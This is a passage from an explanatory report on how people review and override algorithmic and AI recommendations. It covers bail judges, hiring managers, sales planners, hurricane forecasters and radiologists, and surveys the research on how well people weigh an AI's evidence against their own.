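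*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports three further studies that looked for a remedy. Participants made forecasts for money and chose between using their own forecasts and those of an algorithm that experts had built. Many more chose the algorithm when they could adjust its forecasts, and they did better as a result. The size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered. When the task was to predict students' percentile scores on a test, about as many people chose the algorithm when they could change its forecasts by up to two points as when they could change them by up to ten.

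A limit like that also caps the damage, because an adjustment of at most two points can't make a forecast more than two points worse. A loss that small is acceptable if people would otherwise ignore the algorithm. But when an institution can use the algorithm's output directly, the adjustments are worthwhile only if they improve the forecasts.

Other experiments point the opposite way. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore gave people advice on tasks such as guessing a stranger's weight from a photograph or forecasting a song's place in the charts. People relied more on the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people.

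These results conflict less than they appear to, because participants in the appreciation experiments generally hadn't seen the algorithm make mistakes. Their preference for its advice was also weaker when the alternative was their own judgement. National security professionals, who made forecasts for a living, gave the algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did and were less accurate as a result. A typical reviewer is experienced, relies on their own judgement and has seen the system fail, so the aversion results are probably a better guide to how they react when they disagree with it.

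### Outcomes that nobody sees

In real institutions, an override can make it impossible to learn whether it was right. At a bail hearing, for example, a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In many American courts, an algorithm uses facts such as past arrests to give the judge a score for the risk that the defendant will miss court or commit another offence. If the judge jails someone with a low score, nobody can find out whether that person would have done either if released.

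Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the *selective labels problem* in a 2017 paper ("labels" is the machine-learning term for recorded outcomes). It also affects lending and hiring, because a bank never sees whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and a firm never sees how a rejected candidate would have performed. Studying only the defendants whom the judge released doesn't solve the problem, because the judge may have picked the safest of the high-scoring ones, and their good record would then be weak evidence about those still in jail.

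The workaround is to study courts that assign cases to judges more or less at random. Each judge then gets about the same mix of defendants, so differences between judges' results come from their decisions. Some judges are also much more lenient than others, which lets researchers observe outcomes that a stricter judge's decisions would have hidden.

An invented example shows how this works for defendants who all have the same score. One judge releases 80% of them, and 20% of those released go on to miss court or reoffend. A more lenient judge releases 90%, and the figure is 22%. Extending the line to a judge who releases everybody gives 24%, which estimates how the whole group would behave. (With real data, the line runs through many judges, who scatter around it.)

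A judge who released people from this group at random would also get 24%. The stricter judge got 20%, and so evidently knew something that the score left out. Another judge who releases 80% of the group and still gets 24% has chosen no better than chance.

Overrides that are no better than random are worse than no overrides, because they jail lower-risk defendants and free higher-risk ones. Suppose 10% of low-scoring defendants would offend if released, and 40% of high-scoring ones. If a judge picks ten people at random from each group, jails the low scorers and frees the high scorers, the number in jail stays the same but the expected number of offences rises from one to four. To break even, the high scorers the judge frees would have to be as safe as the low scorers they replace.

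### What happens when judges overrule the score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed methods of this kind and applied them to bail decisions in one US city from October 2016 onwards. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have, and most made overrides no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

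So the courtroom contains useful information that the algorithm lacks, and a minority of judges use it well. Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that these judges were more likely to use relevant private information and less likely to overreact to highly salient events. A court could in principle let only these judges override the algorithm, but it would need a long record of randomly assigned cases to tell skill from luck.

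The result assumes that case assignment is as good as random and that the line continues in the same way beyond the most lenient judges. The comparison also treats an override as a mistake if it leads to more of the misconduct that the algorithm predicts, but judges may care about other things too. A judge may free a high-risk defendant who is the only carer of a young child, or jail a low-risk one because any offence would probably be violent. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), call this problem *omitted-payoff bias*. The comparison leaves out something the judge cares about, so a reasonable decision looks like an error.

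Judges respond to things other than the defendant's risk, some of them hard to defend. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that in partisan elections, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates barely changed. An approaching election should not have affected overrides if judges had based them only on what they knew about defendants.

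A recommendation may also change the personal consequences of a decision for the person making it. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. One possible reason is that a judge who frees someone on the algorithm's advice may be blamed less if that person reoffends.

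Given such motives, people can disagree about whether a particular override was wrong. But the motives don't easily justify the average judge's overrides, because an override can fail to reduce misconduct without serving any other purpose of the law. To find out whether overrides were justified, a court would have to record why judges made them and measure the other outcomes the judges wanted.

### Managers who hire against the test

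Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired for low-skilled service jobs, which people often leave quickly. The firms introduced a job test at 131 locations at different times, so the researchers could compare locations that already had the test with those that didn't yet. According to NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, managers learned whether each applicant was in the highest, middle or lowest group. The firms encouraged managers to use this information but let them decide whom to hire.

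After testing began, new workers stayed about 15% longer, so managers hired better with the test than without it. But among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who appeared to overrule the test more often made worse hires on average. If they had overruled it because they knew something useful that the test missed, their hires should have been better.

The researchers inferred overrides from hiring patterns, but a manager who hired someone from the middle group may have done so because the top applicants had found other jobs. Managers also were not randomly assigned to locations. Selective labels are another problem, since there is no record of how long rejected applicants would have stayed. The researchers partly addressed this by looking at high scorers whom a manager first passed over and later hired. These people tended to stay longer than the lower scorers hired ahead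 of them.

Managers may also have had priorities other than long service. NBER notes that their main duty was to fill vacancies, so they may have preferred an applicant who could start on Monday to one who would stay for two years. The firm had reason to discourage that choice, but it would mean that the managers' aims differed from the firm's, not that they were unable to judge people.

### Planners who adjust sales forecasts

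Evidence from sales forecasting is more favorable to reviewers. Companies commonly use software to forecast demand for each product, and planners then adjust the forecasts. Selective labels are much less of a problem here, because the company sees its sales whatever the planner predicted, unless it runs out of stock.

Robert Fildes and colleagues, in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. In three companies, planners' adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help the most, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, and were more often in the wrong direction.

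This pattern fits the condition derived above. A planner who makes a large change probably has a definite reason, such as a coming promotion or the loss of a big customer, so *β* is high. A small change is more likely to be tinkering, which adds noise without much information. The problems with upward changes suggest that planners are optimistic, which is the bias *b*. A company could therefore keep most of the benefit by discouraging small adjustments and asking for evidence behind increases. However, newer forecasting software may already account for promotions and similar events, leaving planners with less to add than in 2009.

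### Hurricane forecasters and a public scoreboard

Every six hours while a storm is active, forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center predict its position and maximum wind speed for up to five days ahead. After the season, the center compares these official forecasts with what happened and with computer models' forecasts from the same occasions. It publishes the results, including a database of individual forecast errors going back to 1970.

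A hurricane's path does not depend on the forecast, so every forecast can be scored and the selective-labels problem does not arise. The main comparison also includes only guidance available in time for the forecaster to use, which makes the AI-alone baseline realistic.

This is only partly a case of overriding, however, because the forecasters consult many models and don't start from any one as the default. Google DeepMind's AI model became one of their sources only in 2025, and forecasts from some of the new AI systems didn't always arrive in time. The comparison therefore shows whether the forecasters' final forecast beats the best AI model among their sources.

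Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) give the full results for 2025 in *Forecast Verification Report*. The table shows average errors, in nautical miles for the storm's track and in knots for its strength.

| Region and time ahead | Track, official | Track, DeepMind | Strength, official | Strength, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 1 day | 31.1 | 26.4 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Atlantic, 3 days | 81.4 | 66.5 | 14.6 | 14.6 |
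| Atlantic, 5 days | 168.5 | 173.1 | 20.4 | 21.9 |
| Eastern Pacific, 1 day | 27.3 | 27.5 | 7.9 | 8.6 |
| Eastern Pacific, 3 days | 52.6 | 45.3 | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| Eastern Pacific, 5 days | 111.9 | 87.3 | 14.2 | 16.7 |

DeepMind usually predicted storm tracks more accurately than the official forecasts did. Cangialosi and colleagues call its short-range advantage in the Atlantic slight, but its errors there were 15% to 18% smaller than the official ones at one to three days. The five-day figures are based on only 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the eastern Pacific. Many of these were for the same storms, so they are not fully independent evidence.

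DeepMind's model kept its lead over the official forecasts in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports figures that James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, compiled for storms up to September 6. The model's track forecasts beat the official ones by as much as 30% at five days. Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026) reports that it was still ahead in both the Atlantic and the Pacific in mid-October. These figures are preliminary and come largely from the Pacific, since the Atlantic had only ten named storms all season and NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) counts one hurricane among them.

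Hurricane Isaias shows how forecasters can make a track less accurate. In early October, physics-based models predicted that it would head towards Louisiana, and DeepMind's model predicted the Florida Panhandle. EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026) reports that the forecasters moved their track east on October 7, but that it still lay west of DeepMind's. By the next morning they were relying more on DeepMind and on an automatic blend of models called HCCA, which the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Isaias Discussion Number 7* (2026) describes as the best track guidance of the year. Isaias came ashore on October 9 near Destin, in the Panhandle.

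The forecasters had reason to hesitate, since several established models disagreed with the new one. But combining a better forecast with worse ones often gives a less accurate result than using the better one alone.

### What the forecasters added

In the eastern Pacific in 2025, the official forecasts of storm strength beat DeepMind's at every lead time, with errors 7% to 21% smaller. In the Atlantic, the two were about level one to four days ahead, and the official forecasts were clearly better at 12 hours, with an error of 6.1 knots against DeepMind's 7.1.

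Blends of models are another automatic alternative to the forecasters. In the eastern Pacific, the best blends were about as accurate on strength as the forecasters, so much of the forecasters' advantage over DeepMind there came from DeepMind's weakness. In the Atlantic, the forecasters did considerably better than HCCA, with an average error at three days of 14.6 knots compared with HCCA's 17.7. Local 10 reports that in 2026, up to early September, HCCA had the best strength forecasts, while DeepMind's were about as accurate as the official ones.

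The forecasters' best results came in the hardest cases, when a storm's maximum winds rose by at least 30 knots within a day, which meteorologists call *rapid intensification*. Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin (2025), in *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview*, found that the official forecasts caught more of these episodes in 2025 than any model available in real time, including DeepMind's. The official forecasts also scored best on a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses.

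DeepMind's model predicted the track of Hurricane Melissa, which devastated Jamaica in October 2025, about as well as the National Hurricane Center's official forecast or slightly better, according to NOAA, the center's parent agency. But the official forecast was more accurate on the storm's strength than every model at nearly every lead time, and it predicted a Category 5 landfall almost three days ahead.

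Information that the models lack probably explains part of this. In eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Dan Brown, the center's operations chief, says that an algorithm doesn't look at live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure. Forecasters upgraded Isaias to a hurricane, for example, because of wind readings from an instrument dropped by an aircraft. They then used aircraft radar to judge how well organised the storm was. Knowing a storm's present strength should help most at short range, which fits the 12-hour result in the Atlantic. But the center also credits AI models, along with better regional hurricane models, with giving forecasters the confidence to predict rapid strengthening.

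The center also issues products for which the comparison has no AI score. For example, it decides when to put a coast under a hurricane watch or warning, which DeepMind's model doesn't do. In both oceans, the forecasters predict the size of the area of strong winds better than an automatic blend does.

Local 10 says the center knowingly gives up some track accuracy to keep its official forecast steady. Models can swing back and forth from one run to the next, and an official forecast that did the same would make it hard to plan an evacuation. Forecasters move their track gradually until they are sure that a shift in the models is real. As with the bail judges, the accuracy score measures only part of what the forecasters are trying to achieve.

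For Hurricane Lowell, which sideswiped Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind had the lowest track errors overall. But its forecasts shifted erratically before settling on an eastward trend, while the official track moved steadily east. Franklin thought the official forecast found the right track sooner.

Consistency is a benefit, but a simple formula could provide it without a person. Averaging DeepMind's last few runs could produce a steadier, though somewhat less accurate, track. Comparing the official forecasts with that smoothed track would show more fairly what the forecasters' judgement adds.

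## Why people combine their own judgement with a machine's badly

The hurricane forecasters could usually see DeepMind's track before they issued their own, so they could have matched its accuracy by copying it. Any reviewer who sees the AI's answer has the same option. A reviewer who weighed all the evidence correctly would depart from that answer only when their own information gave them good reason to, so on average they would do at least as well as the AI alone. When a reviewer makes the results worse, either they weighed the evidence wrongly or the review caused another problem, such as delay.

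*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) expresses the benefit of showing people an AI's output as the most its information could add to what they already know, minus the loss from using that information imperfectly. The paper calls this loss the behavioural penalty.

Avoiding that penalty is hard because the reviewer has to know how reliable the AI is, how reliable their own judgement is, and how much the two depend on the same facts.

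### The radiology experiment

The most detailed evidence on how experts do this comes from Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They paid for or arranged the time of 227 professional radiologists, who diagnosed chest X-rays from 324 past patients of Stanford's hospital system. The radiologists worked under four conditions:

- the X-ray alone
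- the X-ray and the patient's clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results)
- the X-ray and the AI's predictions
- the X-ray, the history and the AI's predictions

The AI, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 X-rays and gave a probability for each condition on a list. It did not use the patient's clinical history, so radiologists who saw the history had information that the AI did not.

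Most of the radiologists (159) saw each patient only once, judging 15 patients under each condition. Another 33 judged the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between encounters with a patient so that they would forget the earlier one. The remaining 35 judged 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. For the last two groups, the researchers could compare the same radiologist's opinion of the same patient with and without the AI.

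Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average opinion of five specialist chest radiologists as the right answer. A radiologist's error was the distance between their stated probability and that answer, so giving a 30% chance to a condition that was present counted as an error of 0.7.

The main analysis covers two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists on these findings, but showing them its predictions didn't help on average. Their error was 0.226 with the X-ray alone, and seeing the AI's predictions changed it by +0.003, which is indistinguishable from zero. Seeing the clinical history reduced their error by about 4%.

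The radiologists did take the AI into account, moving their estimates about 18% closer to its predictions. The average effect combined gains and losses. Seeing the AI's prediction made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but less accurate when it was uncertain. The predictions also improved the accuracy of radiologists who had been unsure and reduced it for those who had been confident that nothing was wrong.

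How accurate the AI appears depends on whose opinions count as the right answer. When the researchers replaced the five specialists' opinions with the pooled opinions of the other participants, the AI beat only 43% to 48% of radiologists. Its average effect ranged from a 3% reduction in error to a 9% increase, depending on the standard. The 9% figure probably overstates the harm, because it treats the participants' unaided opinions as correct and so counts any move away from them towards the AI as an error. The opposite effects of confident and uncertain predictions were much more consistent across the standards.

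### Two errors in weighing the evidence

Agarwal and colleagues then estimated how the radiologists had combined the AI's evidence with their own. They used log-odds, a scale on which independent pieces of evidence simply add up. Someone who weighed everything correctly would give full weight, 1, to their own opinion and full weight to whatever the AI added to it. The model that fitted the radiologists best was instead

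stated log-odds = 0.88 × own log-odds + 0.26 × the AI's evidence,

with the AI's evidence calculated as though the radiologist had not seen the same X-ray.

The radiologists made two errors. They gave the AI only about a quarter of full weight, and they treated its opinion as independent of their own. Underweighting the AI can easily leave people less accurate than the AI alone, but it can't by itself make them less accurate than they would be without the AI, because it still moves them in the right direction, though not far enough. Treating the AI's opinion as independent can make them less accurate than they would be unaided, because they count the same evidence twice.

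Suppose half of a group of patients have pneumonia. An X-ray shows a shadow in 75% of those who have it and 25% of those who don't. A cough appears in 80% of those who have it and 20% of those who don't. The two signs are unrelated among patients with pneumonia, and also among those without it. A doctor knows about both signs, while an AI sees only the X-ray.

Suppose a patient has a shadow but no cough. The odds of pneumonia start at 1 to 1. The shadow multiplies them by three and the missing cough divides them by four, which gives 3 to 4, or 43%, so the doctor correctly leans against pneumonia. The AI then reports a 75% chance, based only on the shadow. The doctor has already counted the shadow and should ignore this figure. If the doctor treats it as new evidence and multiplies the odds by three again, they become 9 to 4, or 69%, and the diagnosis changes to pneumonia.

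Over many patients, the doctor alone would be right 80% of the time, by going with the cough whenever the two signs conflict. The AI alone would be right 75% of the time. The doctor who counts the shadow twice always sides with the X-ray, so the patient's history no longer affects the diagnosis and the doctor's accuracy falls to 75%. But a doctor who gave the AI's report a quarter of its full weight would multiply the odds by only about 1.3, would still go with the cough, and would stay at 80%. Here, giving the report too little weight prevents the harm from counting the shadow twice.

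In the real data, Agarwal and colleagues sorted the radiologists' judgements by what treating the AI as independent would do to them.

| Effect of treating the AI as independent | Share of judgements | Observed change in error | Change if weighed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Right direction, too far | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

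The observed changes, weighted by their shares, add up to about +0.002, which is why the average effect was close to zero. The changes in the last column, weighted the same way, add up to about −0.08. Radiologists who weighed the evidence correctly would have cut their error by roughly a third.

Radiologists sometimes moved their estimates in the wrong direction, which helps to explain why uncertain AI predictions did harm. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists on average raised their estimates, although correct weighing would have lowered them. A prediction of 30% looks like evidence for a condition, because only about 15% of the judgements concerned a condition that was present. But a radiologist who has studied the X-ray and settled on 40% may have reason to lower that estimate after seeing the AI's 30%.

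Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and became more accurate by doing so. This doesn't fit the alternative explanation the researchers considered, that radiologists fear liability and so raise their estimates readily but are reluctant to lower them.

The estimates have some weaknesses. The researchers did not register this part of the analysis in advance, and they worked out the correct weighting using a machine-learning model fitted to the same experiment. The estimates also don't show whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from a mistaken idea of the AI. The participants had read about the AI's performance and seen its output for 50 example patients. That is more than most experiments provide, but it is hard to see how anyone could use it to work out how much an AI's opinion overlaps with their own. Hullman and colleagues'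 objection to calling such behaviour biased therefore still has some merit.

### Do experts elsewhere make the same errors?

The main error seems to differ between professions. In an interview by Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them*, Moehring compares the radiologists with fact-checkers who saw an AI's probability that a statement was true. When the AI was very confident, the fact-checkers did worse than it would have done alone, and they sometimes overrode it even at 95%. Their main error was overrating their own information. The radiologists judged their own evidence about right, presumably because they had spent years reading X-rays, but underrated the AI's. Both groups relied too little on the AI, but telling people how accurate it is would address only the radiologists' problem.

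Underweighting may also fade with experience. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists whose hospital system introduced AI to flag possible blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's flags at first, but only 12% by the second year. Patient mortality didn't change, although the radiologists were handling many more scans.

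This is consistent with radiologists learning how reliable the AI is, but the rejection rate could equally have fallen because they stopped checking carefully. We would need to know how many of the rejected flags were real clots to tell which explanation is right. Some radiologists still rejected half of the AI's flags while others accepted nearly all, and they can't all have been giving the flags the right weight unless their patients or skills differed enormously.

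### Dividing the cases instead of sharing them

If people combine evidence badly, it may be better not to ask them to combine it. Agarwal and colleagues used their results to calculate whether the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist with the AI should make the diagnosis at each level of the AI's prediction. They counted a radiologist's time at $10 per patient and varied the assumed cost of missing a condition.

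For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should take on more cases, up to about 51%. In most of these, they should decide without seeing the AI's prediction. The AI helped radiologists most when it was confident that a condition was absent, but even then the AI alone did better. If radiologists weighed evidence correctly, they should always see the AI's prediction, and it would be worth involving them in many more cases.

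So a hospital could get better diagnoses and save radiologists' time by dividing cases between them and the AI, and the researchers conclude that this is better than having the two work on cases together. This is a strong conclusion to draw from one experiment. The calculation treats one condition at a time, but a single X-ray may show several, and the best policy could send the same X-ray to the AI for one condition and to a radiologist for another. It also assumes that radiologists would behave as before once they knew they were getting only the difficult cases. The AI dates from 2019, and a more accurate one would presumably decide more cases by itself.

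### A model of shared evidence

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, a later paper by Kong, Lyu, Amin and three colleagues (2026), shows more generally when double counting matters. Its model covers yes-or-no questions where both answers are equally likely beforehand.

The model treats evidence as a collection of equally informative cues, each of which points towards the right answer on average but with random error. The person has some cues, the AI has others, and some belong to both. Three quantities matter besides the person's own capability:

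- The AI's *capability*, *m*, is proportional to its number of cues. The person's capability, *h*, works the same way. Either party alone is right with probability Φ(√(capability/2)), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. A capability of 1 gives 76%.
- The *overlap*, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has.
- *Trust*, *t*, is the weight the person gives to the AI's evidence, with 1 as full weight.

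*Correlation neglect* means treating the AI's evidence as independent when it isn't. A person who neglects the overlap completely adds *t* times the AI's log-odds to their own and goes with whichever answer the total favours. The combination is then right with probability

Φ( (*h* + *tm*) / √(2(*h* + *t*(*t* + 2λ)*m*)) ).

The numerator is how strongly the total points to the right answer on average, and the denominator is how much the total varies by chance. Overlap appears only in the denominator. If a shared cue happens to be misleading, its error enters the total twice.

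Comparing this accuracy with that of each party alone gives three regions. The unaided person is best if the AI is weak and the overlap large, specifically if

*m* < *h*(*t* + 2λ − 2)/*t*.

The AI alone is best once

*m* > *h*(2*t* − 1 + √((2*t* − 1)² + 8*t*λ)) / (4*t*λ).

Between these limits, the person and the AI do better together than either does alone. This range is narrow with full trust and an overlap of 90%. The AI makes the person worse until it is 0.8 times as capable as they are, and the AI alone beats the combination once it is about 1.07 times as capable. With an overlap of 50%, the AI never makes the person worse, and the combination stays ahead until the AI is about 1.6 times as capable.

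The table applies the formula to a person with 20 cues, who is right 76.0% of the time when working alone. In every row, the person ignores the overlap.

| AI's cues | Shared cues | AI alone | Combination, full trust | Combination, quarter trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 69.1% | 75.3% | 76.1% |
| 20 | 10 | 76.0% | 79.3% | 78.0% |
| 36 | 18 | 82.9% | 82.2% | 79.4% |

With full trust, each row falls in a different region. The weak AI makes the person less accurate, the equal AI and the person are more accurate together than either is alone, and the strong AI is more accurate alone than with the person. Giving the AI a quarter of full weight removes the harm from the weak AI, as it did for the doctor in the pneumonia example. But the combination is then 3.5 points less accurate than the strong AI alone, instead of 0.7. In the model, underweighting is a much bigger problem than overweighting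 when the AI is the stronger party, as it is in most disputes about human review.

Kong and colleagues also show that if there is any overlap and the person's habits stay the same, a capable enough AI will outperform the combination. Someone who weighed the evidence correctly would give their own opinion less weight as the AI improved, and would never do worse than the AI alone.

### Testing the model on chatbot users

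Kong and colleagues fitted the model to ChatBench, which appears to be the experiment with GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B that Riedl and Weidmann analysed. The online workers answered each multiple-choice question and stated their confidence, then saw the AI's response and gave a final answer. The analysis used 2,199 answers from 315 workers and included only cases where the AI recommended a definite option.

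The workers' accuracy rose from 61% without AI to 82% with it. Workers with GPT-4o were right 85.1% of the time, but GPT-4o alone would have been right 88.4% of the time. Workers with Llama scored 79.5% and Llama alone 78.7%, effectively a tie. The estimated trust was 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.246 to 0.322), so the workers gave the AI a little over a quarter of the rational weight. That is close to the radiologists' 0.26, even though the people and the tasks were very different.

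The comparison somewhat overstates the evidence the workers had from the AI. To measure the AI's evidence on each question, the researchers ran it up to 50 times and counted how often it was right. The workers saw only one response and couldn't know that count. Someone who can't tell when GPT-4o is nearly always right and when it is guessing should give it less weight than someone who can, so part of the apparent undertrust may be a lack of information. The radiologists' figure doesn't have this problem, because they could see the AI's probabilities on their screens.

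The data also can't test the model's most surprising prediction, that a weak AI makes people perform worse. With trust at 0.285, this could happen only if the overlap were more than about 86%. The estimated overlap was 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. It was highest in mathematics, at about 20%, and close to zero in moral reasoning. The researchers could reject the idea that workers ignored the overlap completely, but couldn't tell how much of it workers took into account.

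In a simulation, whenever a worker and the AI disagreed, Kong and colleagues replaced the worker's final choice with whichever answer was statistically more likely to be right. With GPT-4o, this rule chose the AI's answer in about 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the real workers. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points to 87.7%, still slightly below GPT-4o alone. With Llama, the rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the workers, who could read Llama's answer and spot bad reasoning, while the rule used only two numbers.

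These results seem to conflict with Riedl and Weidmann's finding that people working with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone. The main difference is the AI-alone baseline, which was 71% in their analysis and 88.4% here. Leaving out the cases in which the AI gave no definite answer probably explains some of the gap, since those were likely the hardest. Whether people improved on GPT-4o or made it worse seems to depend on how one scores those cases.

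### Knowing when one is right

A reviewer choosing between their own answer and the AI's needs some idea of how likely each is to be right. A person is well *calibrated* if their confidence matches their accuracy, so that they are right about 80% of the time when they are 80% sure. An overconfident reviewer will override the AI too often, and an underconfident one will accept its answers too often. The AI can be badly calibrated too. If it is right only 80% of the time when it states 95% confidence, a reviewer who takes that figure at face value will trust it too much.

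*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) compared the average confidence of each of the 227 radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, when working without the AI, with the share of their diagnoses that matched the specialists' verdict. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those who were better calibrated, meaning their confidence was closer to their accuracy, gained more from the AI. A difference of one standard deviation in calibration was associated with an extra gain of about 0.5 percentage points. Less accurate radiologists also gained more, by about 0.7 points per standard deviation in accuracy, after adjusting for calibration.

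These differences are small in absolute terms, but so was the average gain in accuracy, from 90.09% to 90.61%. This gain doesn't really conflict with the finding of no average improvement, because Martin scored yes-or-no diagnoses of 15 conditions, whereas Agarwal and colleagues' main result concerns stated probabilities for two. The link with calibration was weaker and no longer statistically significant when Martin used a stricter test, measuring calibration separately within ten bands of confidence. The analysis also can't show that training radiologists to judge their own accuracy would make them better at using AI.

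Even a perfectly calibrated reviewer may not know which answers to keep. Someone who is right 75% of the time and claims to be 75% sure of every answer is perfectly calibrated, but just as sure of their wrong answers as their right ones. Their confidence would help them choose only if it were higher when they were right, which psychologists call *metacognitive sensitivity*.

### Limits on what a combination can achieve

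If the person and the machine tend to fail on the same cases, even a perfect way of choosing between their answers can help only a little. In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026), Guo, Wu and Yiu try to derive an exact limit for any rule that produces a final answer from the two parties' answers and confidence levels. According to their theorem, such a rule can beat the better party only if the correlation between the parties' errors is below a threshold. For two parties of equal accuracy not far above chance, the threshold is roughly equal to that accuracy. It is lower when there are more than two possible answers. Below the threshold, the possible gain grows with the difference in the parties' metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well each party's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

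They tested this on people and AI models that had sorted the same images into categories. In the larger dataset, 2,153 human-AI pairs fell below the threshold, and combining their answers beat the better of the two alone by 4.2 points on average. For the 1,847 pairs above it, the gain was 0.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Pairs with a larger difference in sensitivity also gained more, with a gain of 5.8 points in the top third and 2.1 in the bottom third.

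The general pattern is believable, but the mathematics has serious problems. If two parties are each right 75% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the paper's formula puts the best possible accuracy at about 96%, but the true maximum under its own assumptions is about 83%. The impossibility result also conflicts with the finding by Kong and colleagues that correct weighing always beats both parties unless the AI's evidence already includes everything the person knows. If the signals behind the two parties' judgements have a correlation of 0.8, averaging the signals still raises accuracy from 75% to about 76%. The gain shrinks towards zero as the correlation rises, but it doesn't vanish at a threshold. The paper also reports testing 4,000 pairs, although 145 participants and 20 AI models make only 2,900 distinct pairs.

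These results are therefore safer to read as a rule of thumb. When errors are highly correlated, even the best combination would probably gain too little to be worth the trouble.

Even the rule of thumb depends on assumptions that often don't hold for real reviewers. Guo and colleagues assume that each party's confidence follows a bell-shaped signal and tracks its accuracy equally well throughout, with no tiredness or learning. Their predictions remained fairly accurate when they tried other shapes, but they concede that the assumption about confidence fails for chatbots that sound sure of nearly everything. The theory also leaves out conversations that lead the two parties to an answer neither had at first. In the image data, people and AI models answered separately and a formula combined their answers, whereas a reviewer usually sees the AI's answer before settling on their own.

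In the radiology experiment, the radiologists had information that could have improved on the AI's predictions, but they lost the benefit in the way they combined the two. The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When Agarwal and colleagues combined the radiologists' and the AI's judgements statistically, the result was more accurate than 86% of the radiologists. This improvement came even though the radiologists and the AI were looking at the same X-rays and their judgements were clearly correlated. Guo and colleagues suggest that most human-AI combinations disappoint because the human's and the AI's errors are too highly correlated, but this experiment points to a different explanation.

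## Accepting wrong advice and failing to draw out right advice

The radiologists who worked with CheXpert gave its predictions too little weight, but people can also trust a system too much and accept wrong advice. A chatbot also depends on the facts its user types in. Its knowledge doesn't help if the user leaves out an important symptom or overlooks the right answer when it appears. Most of the evidence on these problems comes from nursing and medical diagnosis.

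### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias can lead to an *error of commission*, which means following a wrong recommendation, or an *error of omission*, which means missing something because the system did not flag it. A Patriot missile crew made an error of commission in the 2003 Iraq war when it fired on a friendly aircraft because its system had misidentified the plane. A nurse who overlooks a deteriorating patient because no alarm sounded makes an error of omission.

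*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines commission more narrowly, as following wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. This is useful because someone who follows a usually correct system, and has no contrary information, is unlucky rather than biased when the advice is wrong.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment on each kind of error. In the experiment on errors of commission, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. They believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated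 correctly fell from about 80% to 20%. Among very experienced readers, it fell from 82% to 46%.

In the experiment on omission, ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for cancers the AI missed was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them.

Both experiments were small and included far more AI errors than a reader would meet in practice. It isn't obvious which way this biases the results. Frequent errors should make people more suspicious, so readers might defer even more to a system that rarely fails. But nobody's health depended on these readings, so the readers may have taken less care than they would at work.

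People also trust advice from other people too readily. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether it came from an AI or a human expert.

### Deference alone can't make the result worse than the AI

The AI alone would have found none of the cancers it missed, so the readers who found 39% of them still improved on it, even though they would have found many more without the AI.

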